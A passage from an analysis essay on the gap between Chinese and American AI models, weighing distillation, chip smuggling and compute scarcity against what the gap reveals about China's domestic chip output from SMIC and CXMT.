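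Some of that is their own work. SemiAnalysis calculates that DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a combined measure in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models lag by six to 18 months and calls it remarkable that developers with far smaller budgets have kept the gap so stable.

Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets it skip much of the experimentation that the stronger model required. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide China's AI capabilities into those built on its own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use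 of American models as research tools. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and it would be relatively easy to prevent.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. The Decoder suggests it may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at cyberattacks than its general scores would predict. A distilled model should be weakest where the stronger model gives the fewest useful answers, and American companies restrict their models' answers about hacking. But a model would show the same weakness if its developer had put less effort into hacking.

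A training run also needs only a small part of a country's chips (4% in the earlier example), so a few well-supplied developers can stay close to the frontier while the rest of the country is short of chips. More chips don't guarantee a better model. Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot. Amazon may not have used much of that compute for Ergo.

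The location of the chips makes the gap an even weaker guide to Chinese manufacturing. A White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is true, one of China's best models is almost no evidence of what SMIC and CXMT can make.

### When scarcity would matter more

Training runs may not stay a small part of China's supply. China's stock will grow about 1.5-fold in 2026 if Huawei adds 880,000 H100-equivalents and smugglers bring in as much as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025. If the stock grows at that rate each year and frontier runs keep growing fivefold, a Chinese developer whose run takes 4% of the national stock would need 13% a year later, 44% the year after that, and more than the entire stock in the third year to stay the same distance behind the frontier. Even if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the share would double every year.

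The scale of American projects supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of the total compute ChinaTalk counted for China, including the chips China rents.

A shortage of compute could limit experiments sooner. Dean expects experiments to take up 35% of a leading company's compute by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024, because AI systems will produce research ideas faster than the company can test them. If so, a developer with a fifth of the chips could run about a fifth as many experiments of the same size. It could use methods that others had published or revealed, but it would struggle to find new ones first.

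A developer trains a model once but needs more computing for every answer it gives customers. With a fifth of the chips, it can generate about a fifth as much text from the same model, and benchmark scores don't measure that difference. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed developers are likely to pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, and revenue from AI attracts further investment. A company that can't serve many users gets less feedback and less revenue.

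So far, the measurements don't show this. The UK institute found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, and Raschka's 93 days is the shortest gap in the table. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would be only slightly worse than the average since 2023 and well within the range Epoch AI has recorded.

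### The world's frontier and China's position

A forecast of when the first developer will reach some level of capability hardly depends on SMIC's yields. American developers have set the frontier since 2023, and they use chips from TSMC and memory from Korean and American companies. Errors in estimates of those suppliers' output matter more, but the leading companies could make up for a shortfall by taking a larger share of world supply, leaving smaller companies to bear most of the shortage. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are already adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In Dean's forecast, the leader's share rises about 1.5-fold a year, so if world supply were 1.5 times smaller than expected, the leader could compensate by reaching each share a year early.

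China's position depends much more on its own supply, though the extent depends on policy. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the useful question is what the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down. Extending today's trend would be misleading, because Chinese developers can't copy outputs from models that don't yet exist. Their progress beyond existing American models would depend on domestic capabilities, including the output of SMIC and CXMT. A better estimate of Chinese yields would change a capability forecast the most if American companies slowed down and smuggling and access to rented chips were effectively limited.
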